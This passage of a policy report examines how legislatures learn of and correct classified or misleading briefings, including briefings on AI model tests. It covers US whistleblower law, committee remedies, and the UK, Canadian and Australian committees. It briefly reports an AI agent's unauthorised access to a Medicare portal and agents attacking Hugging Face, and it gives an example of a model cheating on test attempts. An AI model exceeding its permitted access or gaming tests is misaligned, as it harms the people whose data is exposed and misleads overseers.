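Robert Litt, who was Clapper's general counsel, wrote in *Letter published January 3, 2014 in the New York Times* (Litt, 2014) that Clapper had not seen the question beforehand. Litt wrote that several days after the hearing he told one of Wyden's staff that Clapper knew his answer was inaccurate. He said they couldn't correct it publicly because the programme was classified. Wyden's spokesman, quoted in Star Tribune's *Intelligence chief apologizes for 'erroneous' answer to Congress on NSA data collection*, said Clapper's staff admitted the error but refused to correct the public record.

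Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the programme in June. On 21 June, 101 days after the hearing, Clapper (2013) wrote to the committee's chairman that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" and apologised. He said he had been thinking about the content of communications and "simply didn't think of" the telephone records. But the Washington Examiner's *James Clapper avoids charges for 'clearly erroneous' surveillance testimony* recounts that he said in a television interview that month that he had chosen the "least untruthful" answer. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because someone who had not thought of the programme would have had no reason to look for the least untruthful answer.

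Litt argued that it would have been irrational for Clapper to lie, since every member of the committee already knew about the programme. *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, agrees that Clapper couldn't have meant to deceive the committee, but says that the public was deceived and the committee shares the blame. Many other legislators later said that they, like the public, had learned about the programme from Snowden.

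The committee couldn't contradict Clapper without confirming a secret programme. It could have started the Senate's procedure for disclosing classified information, but that might have required a vote of the full Senate. Wyden could have revealed the programme in a Senate speech without risking prosecution, but the Senate could have disciplined him and removed him from the committee. FAS suggests the committee could have taken a milder step and announced that the hearing record contained errors and that nobody should rely on it. Reporters might have guessed which answer was wrong, but the committee would at least have stopped endorsing the record.

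Officials could also avoid the problem by refusing to answer, but they would have to refuse every public question of that kind, because refusing only when the true answer is yes would give the secret away. An official who never comments publicly on whether a particular AI model crossed the NSA's threshold can decline without lying or revealing anything.

### The lawful route for intelligence whistleblowers

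An intelligence employee who knows that a classified briefing was wrong can use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026), from the inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies, describes the process:

1. The employee or contractor sends a complaint to the inspector general, who decides whether it is an "urgent concern". If it isn't, the process ends.
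2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general forwards it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
4. If it doesn't, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must follow the director's guidance on how to do so securely.

An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a policy disagreement. The definition also covers a false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity, so the Act seems well suited to complaints about a misleading briefing. For AI tests, it is again unclear whether checking a company's model counts as an intelligence activity.

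In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president was urgent and credible. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, didn't forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within the required seven days, because the Justice Department advised that it didn't concern an intelligence activity. The committees received it about three weeks late, after a House subpoena and a public dispute. The law now gives the inspector general sole authority to decide what is urgent, so a director should no longer be able to overrule that decision.

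Few complaints reach the committees. From October 2025 to March 2026, the inspector general's office received seven and forwarded none. It found that three were not urgent and that two came from people who had no right to use the process. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. These figures don't prove obstruction, because some of the complaints were weak, including one that was essentially an employment grievance.

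People who complain also risk their careers. The 1998 Act did not forbid reprisals, but later laws do. In the same six months, the inspector general's office completed six investigations into alleged reprisals and partly substantiated one. Either most of the allegations were unfounded or reprisals are hard to prove.

### A complaint that stalled for eight months

In 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. The employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political purposes and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime. The employee finished submitting the complaint on 21 May, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers.

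On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she couldn't tell whether they were credible. Two days later the employee asked to contact the committees, and Johnson's office requested security guidance from Gabbard's office. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson concluded that the allegation about the report did not appear credible. Her conclusion didn't affect the employee's right to go to Congress, and the employee's lawyers say they didn't learn of it until February 2026.

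Bertrand (2026) reports in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence and reporting* that the inspector general's office asked for the guidance "at least monthly". Gabbard's general counsel later blamed the complexity of the classification. The Gang of Eight saw the complaint in early February 2026, almost eight months after the first request, as *The Wall Street Journal* was revealing that it existed. Members had to hand it back and couldn't take notes.

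Democrats said the law had given Gabbard 21 days. *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*, by Martina, reports her reply that this deadline applies only to complaints an inspector general finds both urgent and credible. She was right about that. The subject was also unusually sensitive, and Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, wrote that he would probably not have classed the allegations as urgent.

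But the employee was entitled to security guidance even if the complaint wasn't credible. Gabbard said she first learned on 4 December that she needed to provide it and took "immediate action". She said she didn't see the complaint until around late January, according to CBS News. The law sets no deadline for guidance, so her office could delay without clearly breaking it.

The Gang of Eight's access didn't end the dispute. On 9 February, Gabbard's general counsel warned the employee's lawyer that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material while briefing legislators, according to the Associated Press's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). Two weeks later, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees complained that the employee still had no guidance. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI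 on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, adds that Gabbard's office had refused to show the Gang of Eight the unredacted intelligence report, citing executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some deliberations private.

### What S. 4615 would change for whistleblowers

Section 306 of S. 4615 would require inspectors general to provide the security guidance within seven calendar days, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill. In the Gabbard case, the guidance would have been due on 13 June 2025. A director could no longer delay a complaint about her own office by not replying. But an inspector general might still follow an agency's rule that only the Gang of Eight may hear about a subject, so an employee could get prompt guidance and still not reach the full committees.

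Section 608 would require an agency to tell the intelligence committees when it refers a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. That would help members notice if an agency answered a complaint by accusing the person who made it.

Wyden welcomed the guidance provision but said it didn't help people who fear retaliation and don't want the director to see the details of their complaint at all. He offered an amendment to restore protections that earlier committee bills had contained, in some cases for five years. The committee rejected it 9 to 8, with every Republican voting against it. The report gives Wyden's reasons but none from the majority. Five Republicans, including the chairman, Tom Cotton, added their own views to the report, but only on domestic intelligence work and intelligence sharing with Israel.

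### AI staff who think Congress was misinformed

Many people who test frontier models don't work for an intelligence agency, so the 1998 Act doesn't cover them. One of the complainants the inspector general turned away had accused a defence contractor of using Top Secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries as unclassified. Because the complainant's employer didn't qualify, the inspector general could only refer the case elsewhere. An engineer at an AI company would probably get the same response unless the company worked for an intelligence agency.

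| Who notices the error | Route to Congress | Protection against reprisals | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tester or contractor | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Federal law on intelligence staff | An AI test may not count as an intelligence activity |
| CAISI tester | Any member, for unclassified information | Federal employees' whistleblower law | Much stricter limits on classified results |
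| Evaluator on a civilian federal contract | A member or committee staff | Federal contractors' whistleblower law | Covers serious wrongdoing or danger, not every wrong score |
| AI company employee | No special route | California law, for some safety staff | Secrecy terms; unclear whether Congress counts |
| Evaluator hired by the company | No special route | Mostly the contract | The company may control what the evaluator discloses |

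Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. It would bar companies from punishing employees, former employees and independent contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations to Congress, regulators or their own managers. Violations would include failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. Workers couldn't sign these rights away, and anyone punished for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 if it hasn't passed.

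The bill's protection would depend on the kind of error an employee reports. Knowingly lying to Congress is already a federal crime, so an employee who reported such a lie by the company should be protected. An employee who reported an honest mistake would have to connect it to a danger or another breach of law to qualify. The bill also wouldn't authorise anyone to reveal classified results.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, "a federal authority" or certain people inside the company. It isn't clear whether a congressional committee counts as a federal authority, and the Act doesn't protect outside contractors.

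Suppose an official gives a committee a score that an outside evaluator knows is wrong, and the evaluator has signed a nondisclosure agreement like METR's with OpenAI. The committee could subpoena her so that she can talk without breaching the agreement, because such agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law compels. But the minority party can't issue a subpoena alone. It would be simpler for every testing agreement to let anyone who worked on a test tell the committees that a briefing had misstated it. To protect trade secrets, the exception could cover results and test conditions but not model weights or training methods.

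Testers should be able to record most disagreements without becoming whistleblowers. Each tester could have the right to add a short dissent to the test report, as agencies did when they disagreed with parts of the 2002 Iraq estimate, and the testing agency would have to include it in the briefing. The agency might choose testers who rarely object, but a written right to dissent would take very little to provide.

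### What a committee can do

**A written correction** is the mildest remedy. In February 2011 the Justice Department wrote to Grassley denying that federal agents had knowingly let guns go to Mexico. It withdrew the letter ten months later, after its own documents contradicted the denial. Clapper's correction also followed outside disclosure, so requesting a correction may not achieve much on its own. Outsiders can't tell how often corrections about secret programmes work, because the corrections are usually secret too.

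**Recalling a witness** makes an error harder to ignore. In November 1986 Elliott Abrams, a State Department official, failed to tell the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had asked Brunei for money for the Contras. He returned two weeks later and apologised to angry senators. But members have to know enough to challenge the original answer. And if the second hearing is closed, people who heard the first answer in public may never learn that it was wrong.

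Legislators can test a claim against evidence by **demanding documents**, as the committee did in its study of CIA interrogations. This works best when the agency needs something from Congress, as when the Bush administration wanted a surveillance law in 2007. Without such leverage, a request can achieve little, even when it comes from the eight members with the widest access to secrets, as the refusal in the Gabbard case shows.

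**A subpoena** is a legal order, but enforcing one against the executive branch is slow. The House subpoenaed documents about the false 2011 letter and held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in June 2012, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute him. Even though the dispute didn't concern classified information, it took until January 2016 for a judge to order the department to release many of the documents.

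Subpoenaing an AI company might be faster, since the company can't claim executive privilege. But the Justice Department can sue to stop the company from complying, as it did in 1976 when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for records of national security wiretaps. The appeals court pressed both sides to compromise, and they eventually did. A committee that wants a developer's copy of a classified test result could face a similar lawsuit.

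**Withholding money or confirmations** gives officials a more immediate reason to cooperate. In early 2013, senators wanted the legal opinions on killing American citizens abroad with drones. The Obama administration gave the intelligence committees access to some of them just before John Brennan's confirmation hearing for CIA director, and released more to the Senate committee before it voted on him. Senators rarely have a confirmation pending when they need information. S. 4615 would also end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence, who advise on what agencies tell Congress.

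Congress can hold back part of a budget until it receives specified information. The defence act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel money to obtain unedited video of strikes on boats. Withholding a small amount puts pressure on officials without stopping useful work. But if the condition is in a classified annex, most members and all voters may be unaware of it, so the agency faces less political pressure.

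**Referral for prosecution** is the most severe remedy and rarely leads to a conviction. The main charges are perjury, obstruction and false statements, which are difficult to prove, according to Justia Verdict's *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying* (2013). *Happy Anniversary To Washington's "Least Untruthful" Witness* (Turley, 2018) cites a 2007 study that found only six people convicted of perjury or related offences involving Congress since the 1940s. Intelligence officials have usually received light punishments. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, pleaded no contest in 1977 after misleading senators about Chile, and received a $2,000 fine and a suspended sentence. Elliott Abrams pleaded guilty in 1991 to withholding information from Congress, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned him the next year.

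The Justice Department never charged Clapper and didn't explain why, and the five-year time limit expired in March 2018. A lawyer who works on national security cases told the Washington Examiner that Clapper could have argued he hadn't lied to the committee because it already knew the truth. Secret evidence is another obstacle to prosecution. In 1989 a judge dismissed false-statement charges against a former CIA station chief, Joseph Fernandez, because the attorney general wouldn't allow classified information in court.

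Prosecutors also work for the president, who may want to protect his own officials or punish his critics. In September 2025 they charged former FBI director James Comey with lying to Congress, days after Trump publicly called for his prosecution. A judge dismissed the case two months later because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Congress therefore has more control over money and confirmations than over a criminal case.

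### A correction rule for AI tests

None of these remedies sets a deadline for correcting an honest mistake. For AI tests, Congress could require an agency to notify everyone who received a briefing within seven days of learning that a reported result has materially changed. A change would be material if:

- the model moves to the other side of a threshold;
- a retest or rescoring gives a result outside the uncertainty range in the briefing;
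- the briefing misstated the model's version, its safeguards or the number of attempts;
- the testers no longer support the main finding.

Suppose an agency reports that a model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, for which the 95% Wilson interval is about 49% to 94%. The testers then read the logs and find that the model cheated in four of the successes. The corrected rate is 40%, which is below the interval, so the agency would have to notify the committee. If the model had cheated in only three, the rate would be 50%, just inside the interval.

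An agency that ran very few attempts would have a range so wide that it would seldom have to correct anything. The rule should therefore apply the range only to retests, because their results can differ by chance. The agency should correct every counting or scoring error, though small ones could wait for the next quarterly report. A result for a newer version of the model would need a new notice, because the old result may still be right for the old version.

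The lead tester should be able to send the correction directly to the committee if agency leaders miss the deadline. The agency and the committee would agree on a secure channel before the original briefing, so the tester wouldn't have to wait for guidance as the employee in the Gabbard case did. If the error was in public testimony and the correct answer is classified, the committee could publish the kind of notice that FAS suggested.

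Officials may avoid retests if each one could embarrass them. Congress could reduce that incentive by requiring retests of a few results each year and by not penalising prompt corrections. It could reserve budget cuts and referrals for cases where officials knew a result was wrong and let the correction deadline pass.

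## How other parliaments are informed

American law entitles some legislators to hear about certain secrets before officials act on them. In Britain, where UK AISI tests many of the same models as CAISI, no statute requires ministers to tell Parliament about a secret operation beforehand. Only one parliamentary committee sees classified material regularly, and the prime minister has a say in who sits on it, what it examines and what it publishes.

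### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) dates from 1994. It oversees MI5, which works mainly inside Britain; MI6, which spies abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Its present powers come from the Justice and Security Act 2013. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then appoints its own members.

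A prime minister can therefore keep a critic off the committee but can't choose who leads it, because its members elect the chair. In 2020 Boris Johnson reportedly wanted Chris Grayling for the job. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won it with opposition votes, and the party expelled him from its parliamentary group for several months.

An agency must give the committee any information it requests unless a minister vetoes the release. Before 2013 the heads of the agencies could refuse on their own authority. A minister may veto the release of sensitive information, such as details of sources or operations, on national security grounds. Ministers may also withhold anything they would properly refuse to give an ordinary select committee, a much broader ground. The committee also has to know what to ask for, since the agencies have no general duty like the American one to keep it "fully and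 currently informed".

The committee's power to examine operations is more limited. It can examine a particular operation if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, or if the prime minister asks it to. Otherwise it can consider only information that the agencies or departments volunteer.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes the checks that the committee's reports go through before publication. The agencies correct factual errors and then request cuts, and the committee requires them to explain what damage each passage would do. If the committee rejects a cut that an agency considers vital, the head of the agency must come and argue for it. The report then goes to the prime minister, who can require the committee to remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The published report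 marks each cut with asterisks.

The Act sets no deadline for the prime minister's decision. In October 2019 the committee sent Johnson a report on Russia, and he did not clear it before Parliament dissolved for an election. The government then took until July 2020 to set up a new committee, which published the report that month.

### What the committee heard about detainees

The committee's worst documented failure concerned prisoners held by the United States and other countries after September 2001. In March 2005 it reported that British intelligence staff had conducted or witnessed more than 2,000 interviews in Afghanistan, Iraq and Guantánamo Bay. The staff had reported fewer than 15 actual or possible breaches of British policy or international conventions. In July 2007 the committee examined rendition, the transfer of prisoners between countries outside normal legal procedures. It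 found no evidence that the agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", in which the prisoner faces a real risk of torture.

A court case then uncovered documents the committee hadn't seen. Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, said that interrogators had tortured him after his arrest in Pakistan in 2002. In 2008 his lawyers asked the High Court in London to make the government disclose what it knew, and officials found 42 relevant documents. The court learned that earlier searches had missed them, so the committee had never received them. The court said the committee could not have written its 2007 report in the same terms if it had seen them.

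In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish a summary of what American officials had told MI5 about Mohamed's treatment, which included sleep deprivation and threats. Lord Neuberger, one of the judges, recalled that the agencies had used the committee's 2005 report to deny knowing of any ill-treatment of detainees they had interviewed. He wrote that in this case the denial "does not seem to have been true". A poor search could explain the missing documents, but it is harder to explain why nobody who remembered the case corrected the committee's report.

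More evidence appeared in 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. Papers in an abandoned Libyan government office showed that MI6 had helped deliver Abdel Hakim Belhaj, an opponent of Gaddafi, and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, to Libya in 2004, three years before the committee reported that it had found no evidence of complicity. The British government apologised to the couple in May 2018.

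Ministers also gave Parliament wrong information because their American allies had misinformed them. They assured MPs that no rendition flights had used British territory, but in February 2008 the foreign secretary disclosed that two had stopped in 2002 at Diego Garcia, a British island with an American base. American officials had only just found the records. Checking the ministers' statements against British files would probably not have exposed the error.

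Sir Peter Gibson, a retired judge, began an inquiry into the treatment of detainees in 2010, but the government ended it in January 2012 because the police were starting to investigate the Libyan cases. In December 2013 the committee agreed to take over the questions he had identified, according to *PM Written Statement*, a 2018 statement by Theresa May, then prime minister.

The committee published two reports in June 2018, one on current policy and the other, the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), on the years 2001 to 2010. Human Rights Watch (2018), a campaign group, summarised the findings on the earlier period:

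- British agencies gave questions to foreign services in 232 cases after they knew or suspected that detainees were suffering mistreatment.
- British personnel witnessed mistreatment 13 times.
- In three cases, an agency offered to help pay for a rendition.
- In two cases, British personnel were party to mistreatment that others carried out.

The government's reply emphasised different findings from the same report. May (2018) noted that the committee had found no evidence that British personnel had themselves physically mistreated detainees, or that any rendition flight had carried a detainee through the United Kingdom. Both summaries are accurate, but they give readers very different impressions of what the agencies had done.

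The 2005 figure of fewer than 15 cases covers breaches that staff reported from interviews in three places, while the 2018 figures of more than 200 cases cover cooperation with foreign services over a decade. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much the agencies had hidden. But the committee's earlier reports had given little sign of a problem on this scale.

The 2018 inquiry also ended early. The committee had read about 40,000 documents and wanted to question officers involved at the time. May's government allowed it only a few witnesses and restricted what they could discuss. The committee had no power to summon the rest, so it decided it couldn't produce a credible full account and published what it had. In 2019, the government refused to set up another judge-led inquiry.

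The Senate's study of CIA interrogations also relied on documents instead of new interviews, but its staff could search millions of pages themselves. A committee that depends on an agency's own searches should ask for a signed description of where officials looked and what they left out. For AI tests, it should also have a right to question the people who ran them.

### Staff, money and remit

The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, employs the committee's staff. This became a serious conflict in 2013, when the committee began to oversee two Cabinet Office units. The government promised safeguards until the staff could move elsewhere, but the committee complained in its 2025 report that officials had "completely ignored" those promises in recent years. Lord Beamish, its chair, called the result an "oversight crisis", according to The Record's *British intelligence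 facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*.

The committee also had fewer staff to oversee larger organisations. Its budget fell from £1.84 million in 2013 to £1.425 million in 2024/25, and its authorised staff fell from about 15 to nine. Over the same period, the two Cabinet Office units more than doubled in size. The committee acknowledged that it had at times been unable to perform its legal functions. No committee existed for 200 days in 2024, between the dissolution of Parliament in May and the appointment of new members in December.

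Ministers seem to have accepted much of the committee's case, although the committee has an obvious interest in asking for more money. In *Lord Mandelson*, Beamish (2026) told the House of Lords in February that the committee had met the prime minister in 2025 for the first time in ten years, and that its budget had since increased. Talks about moving the staff out of the Cabinet Office were continuing. In April, Jarvis (2026), a minister, wrote in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that officials were still working with the committee to find the best arrangement.

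The dispute over the committee's remit matters more for AI. The 2013 Act names only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and a memorandum of understanding between the committee and the prime minister lists the other bodies the committee oversees, such as Defence Intelligence. In 2012 the government promised that the committee would oversee "substantively all" of the government's intelligence and security work. But since 2018 the government has given more of that work to ordinary departments without adding their teams to the list.

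In 2023 Parliament passed a law requiring the government only to consider whether to revise the memorandum. Officials wrote to the committee about this on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved and the committee ceased to exist.

### Who can see UK AISI's unpublished results

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Useful Links* page lists the organisations that committee oversees, and none of them is in the department. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee oversees the department's spending, administration and policy, so it is formally responsible for overseeing UK AISI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, followed this arrangement when he renamed the institute in February 2025, explaining the change in a letter to the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah (Kyle, 2025).

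This arrangement is a poor fit for the institute's work, which Kyle described in the same letter as focused on AI risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The science committee can take evidence on the institute's budget, methods and published findings. But according to the Intelligence and Security Committee, ordinary select committees don't have the computer systems, storage or vetted staff to handle classified material routinely. Government guidance also lets civil servants withhold information from those committees for national security or commercial reasons.

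In practice, neither committee has a dependable right to UK AISI's classified results. The science committee's remit covers them, but it lacks the means to handle classified material. The ISC can handle such material, though it has no clear remit to request it from the institute. It might obtain some results from GCHQ if the institute has shared them with GCHQ, but it would have to know that they existed. The ISC also claims that its remit already extends to all intelligence and security work across government. On that reading it could ask UK AISI directly, but a department that disagreed could refuse.

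Something similar happened to the Investment Security Unit, which checks whether foreign investments threaten national security. The government moved the unit from the business department into a part of the Cabinet Office that the ISC oversees, but left scrutiny of it with the business committee, which can't routinely see classified information.

UK AISI publishes more than the American testers do, including detailed posts on Claude Mythos. But in 2024 it said it would publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. In May 2024 it published scores for five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", so a legislator could learn that one model was better than the others at a dangerous task but not which company had made it.

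In May 2026 UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share information on frontier AI capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. Australian officials could therefore receive unpublished findings that British MPs outside the government have no clear right to see.

The simplest solution would be to add UK AISI's classified work to the ISC's memorandum, which the committee and the prime minister can agree to do without a new law. Even a letter might be enough. In 2020 the foreign and defence secretaries used one to add the National Cyber Force, which carries out cyber operations, to the committee's remit without updating the memorandum. The science committee could keep everything else, so that material it can now discuss freely wouldn't move to a committee whose reports need the prime minister's clearance. The ISC would also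 need technical staff to check benchmarks. One of its members, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, is an engineer, but she couldn't do all of that work alone.

MPs can also demand government papers through a humble address, a formal request to the king that ministers are expected to obey. In February 2026 the Commons used one to demand papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026) reports that the committee (ISC) agreed a procedure with the Cabinet Office, examined one proposed redaction and directed officials to make it. MPs could demand UK AISI's test reports the same way, with the ISC deciding what to redact. But the Commons has to pass such a motion, and a government with a majority can usually defeat it.

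### Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians

Canada created its committee by law in 2017. Members come from both chambers and must obtain a Top Secret clearance, which members of Congress don't need. They also give up parliamentary privilege as a defence, so a member who reveals a secret in a speech can be prosecuted. In return they get wide access, but they can't see cabinet secrets or the identities of confidential sources. Ministers can also refuse to share some operational details if they give reasons.

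The Canadian model's main advantage for AI is that the committee's remit is defined by subject. It can review any department's activity that relates to national security or intelligence, unless a minister decides that reviewing a current operation would cause harm. Canada's AI safety institute is in the industry department, but the committee could probably examine its tests for cyber or weapons risks. The British committee's remit is defined by a list of named bodies, which would exclude the same work.

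Canada's prime minister has at least as much influence over the committee as Britain's has over its counterpart. He recommends the members, chooses the chair and can order cuts to its reports. In 2021 the House of Commons demanded papers about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The government sent the papers to the committee instead, and opposition members objected that it answered to the prime minister. Another group of MPs later examined the papers with help from retired judges and concluded that officials had hidden most of the disputed material to avoid embarrassment, not to protect national security.

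Clearances also don't guarantee that members will agree on what they read. In June 2024 the committee reported that some parliamentarians had knowingly helped foreign states, but the public version left out their names. Two party leaders then read the secret version. Elizabeth May said she was greatly relieved, while Jagmeet Singh said he was more alarmed than before. In January 2025 a public inquiry found no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament. It also found that parts of the committee's account went further than the intelligence did, so committees, like agencies, can evidently leave out the caveats in secret evidence.

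### Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach

Australia's government couldn't have promptly told legislators about a breach by an OpenAI agent because it didn't know about it. On 18 June 2026 the agent gained access to non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August, during a review that followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed a publicly available government address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach late that month, and on 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

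The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took at least 44 of those days to notice it, then waited between ten days and about six weeks to report it. A legal duty to report within 48 hours of discovery would have shortened only the reporting delay. To detect a breach sooner, a company has to monitor its agents as they run. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon testified that OpenAI now monitors its agents during tests and that it had reported a later incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

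Kwon said the report was slow because OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first and its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical contacts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. If so, even a strict duty on ministers to inform Parliament would have achieved nothing unless the company also had a duty to inform ministers. The government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

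The hearing was public, so all legislators and voters could learn the dates and judge the excuses. But the committee depended heavily on OpenAI's own account, including its assurance that the agent had not reached any personal health records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. A government taskforce is investigating separately.

### The committees compared

| Committee | Who appoints members | What officials may withhold | Who controls publication | Is AI testing covered? |
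|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Party leaders in Congress | Some sensitive details; notice of some covert actions can go to the Gang of Eight alone | The committees, but if the president objects the full chamber may have to vote | Partly: they oversee the NSA, but no law clearly requires reports on its tests of commercial models |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Each House, from the prime minister's nominees | Anything a minister vetoes on the grounds in the 2013 Act | The prime minister can require cuts | Not UK AISI by name; GCHQ's own work is covered |
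| UK science committee | MPs | Classified and commercially sensitive material | The committee | Yes, but without routine access to classified results |
| Canadian committee of parliamentarians | The government, on the prime minister's recommendation | Cabinet secrets, sources' identities and some operational details | The prime minister can require cuts | Probably, where tests relate to national security |
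| Australian AI committee | Both chambers | Sensitive government material, under ministers' claims of public interest | The committee | It can investigate AI incidents, but has no standing duty on companies to report them |
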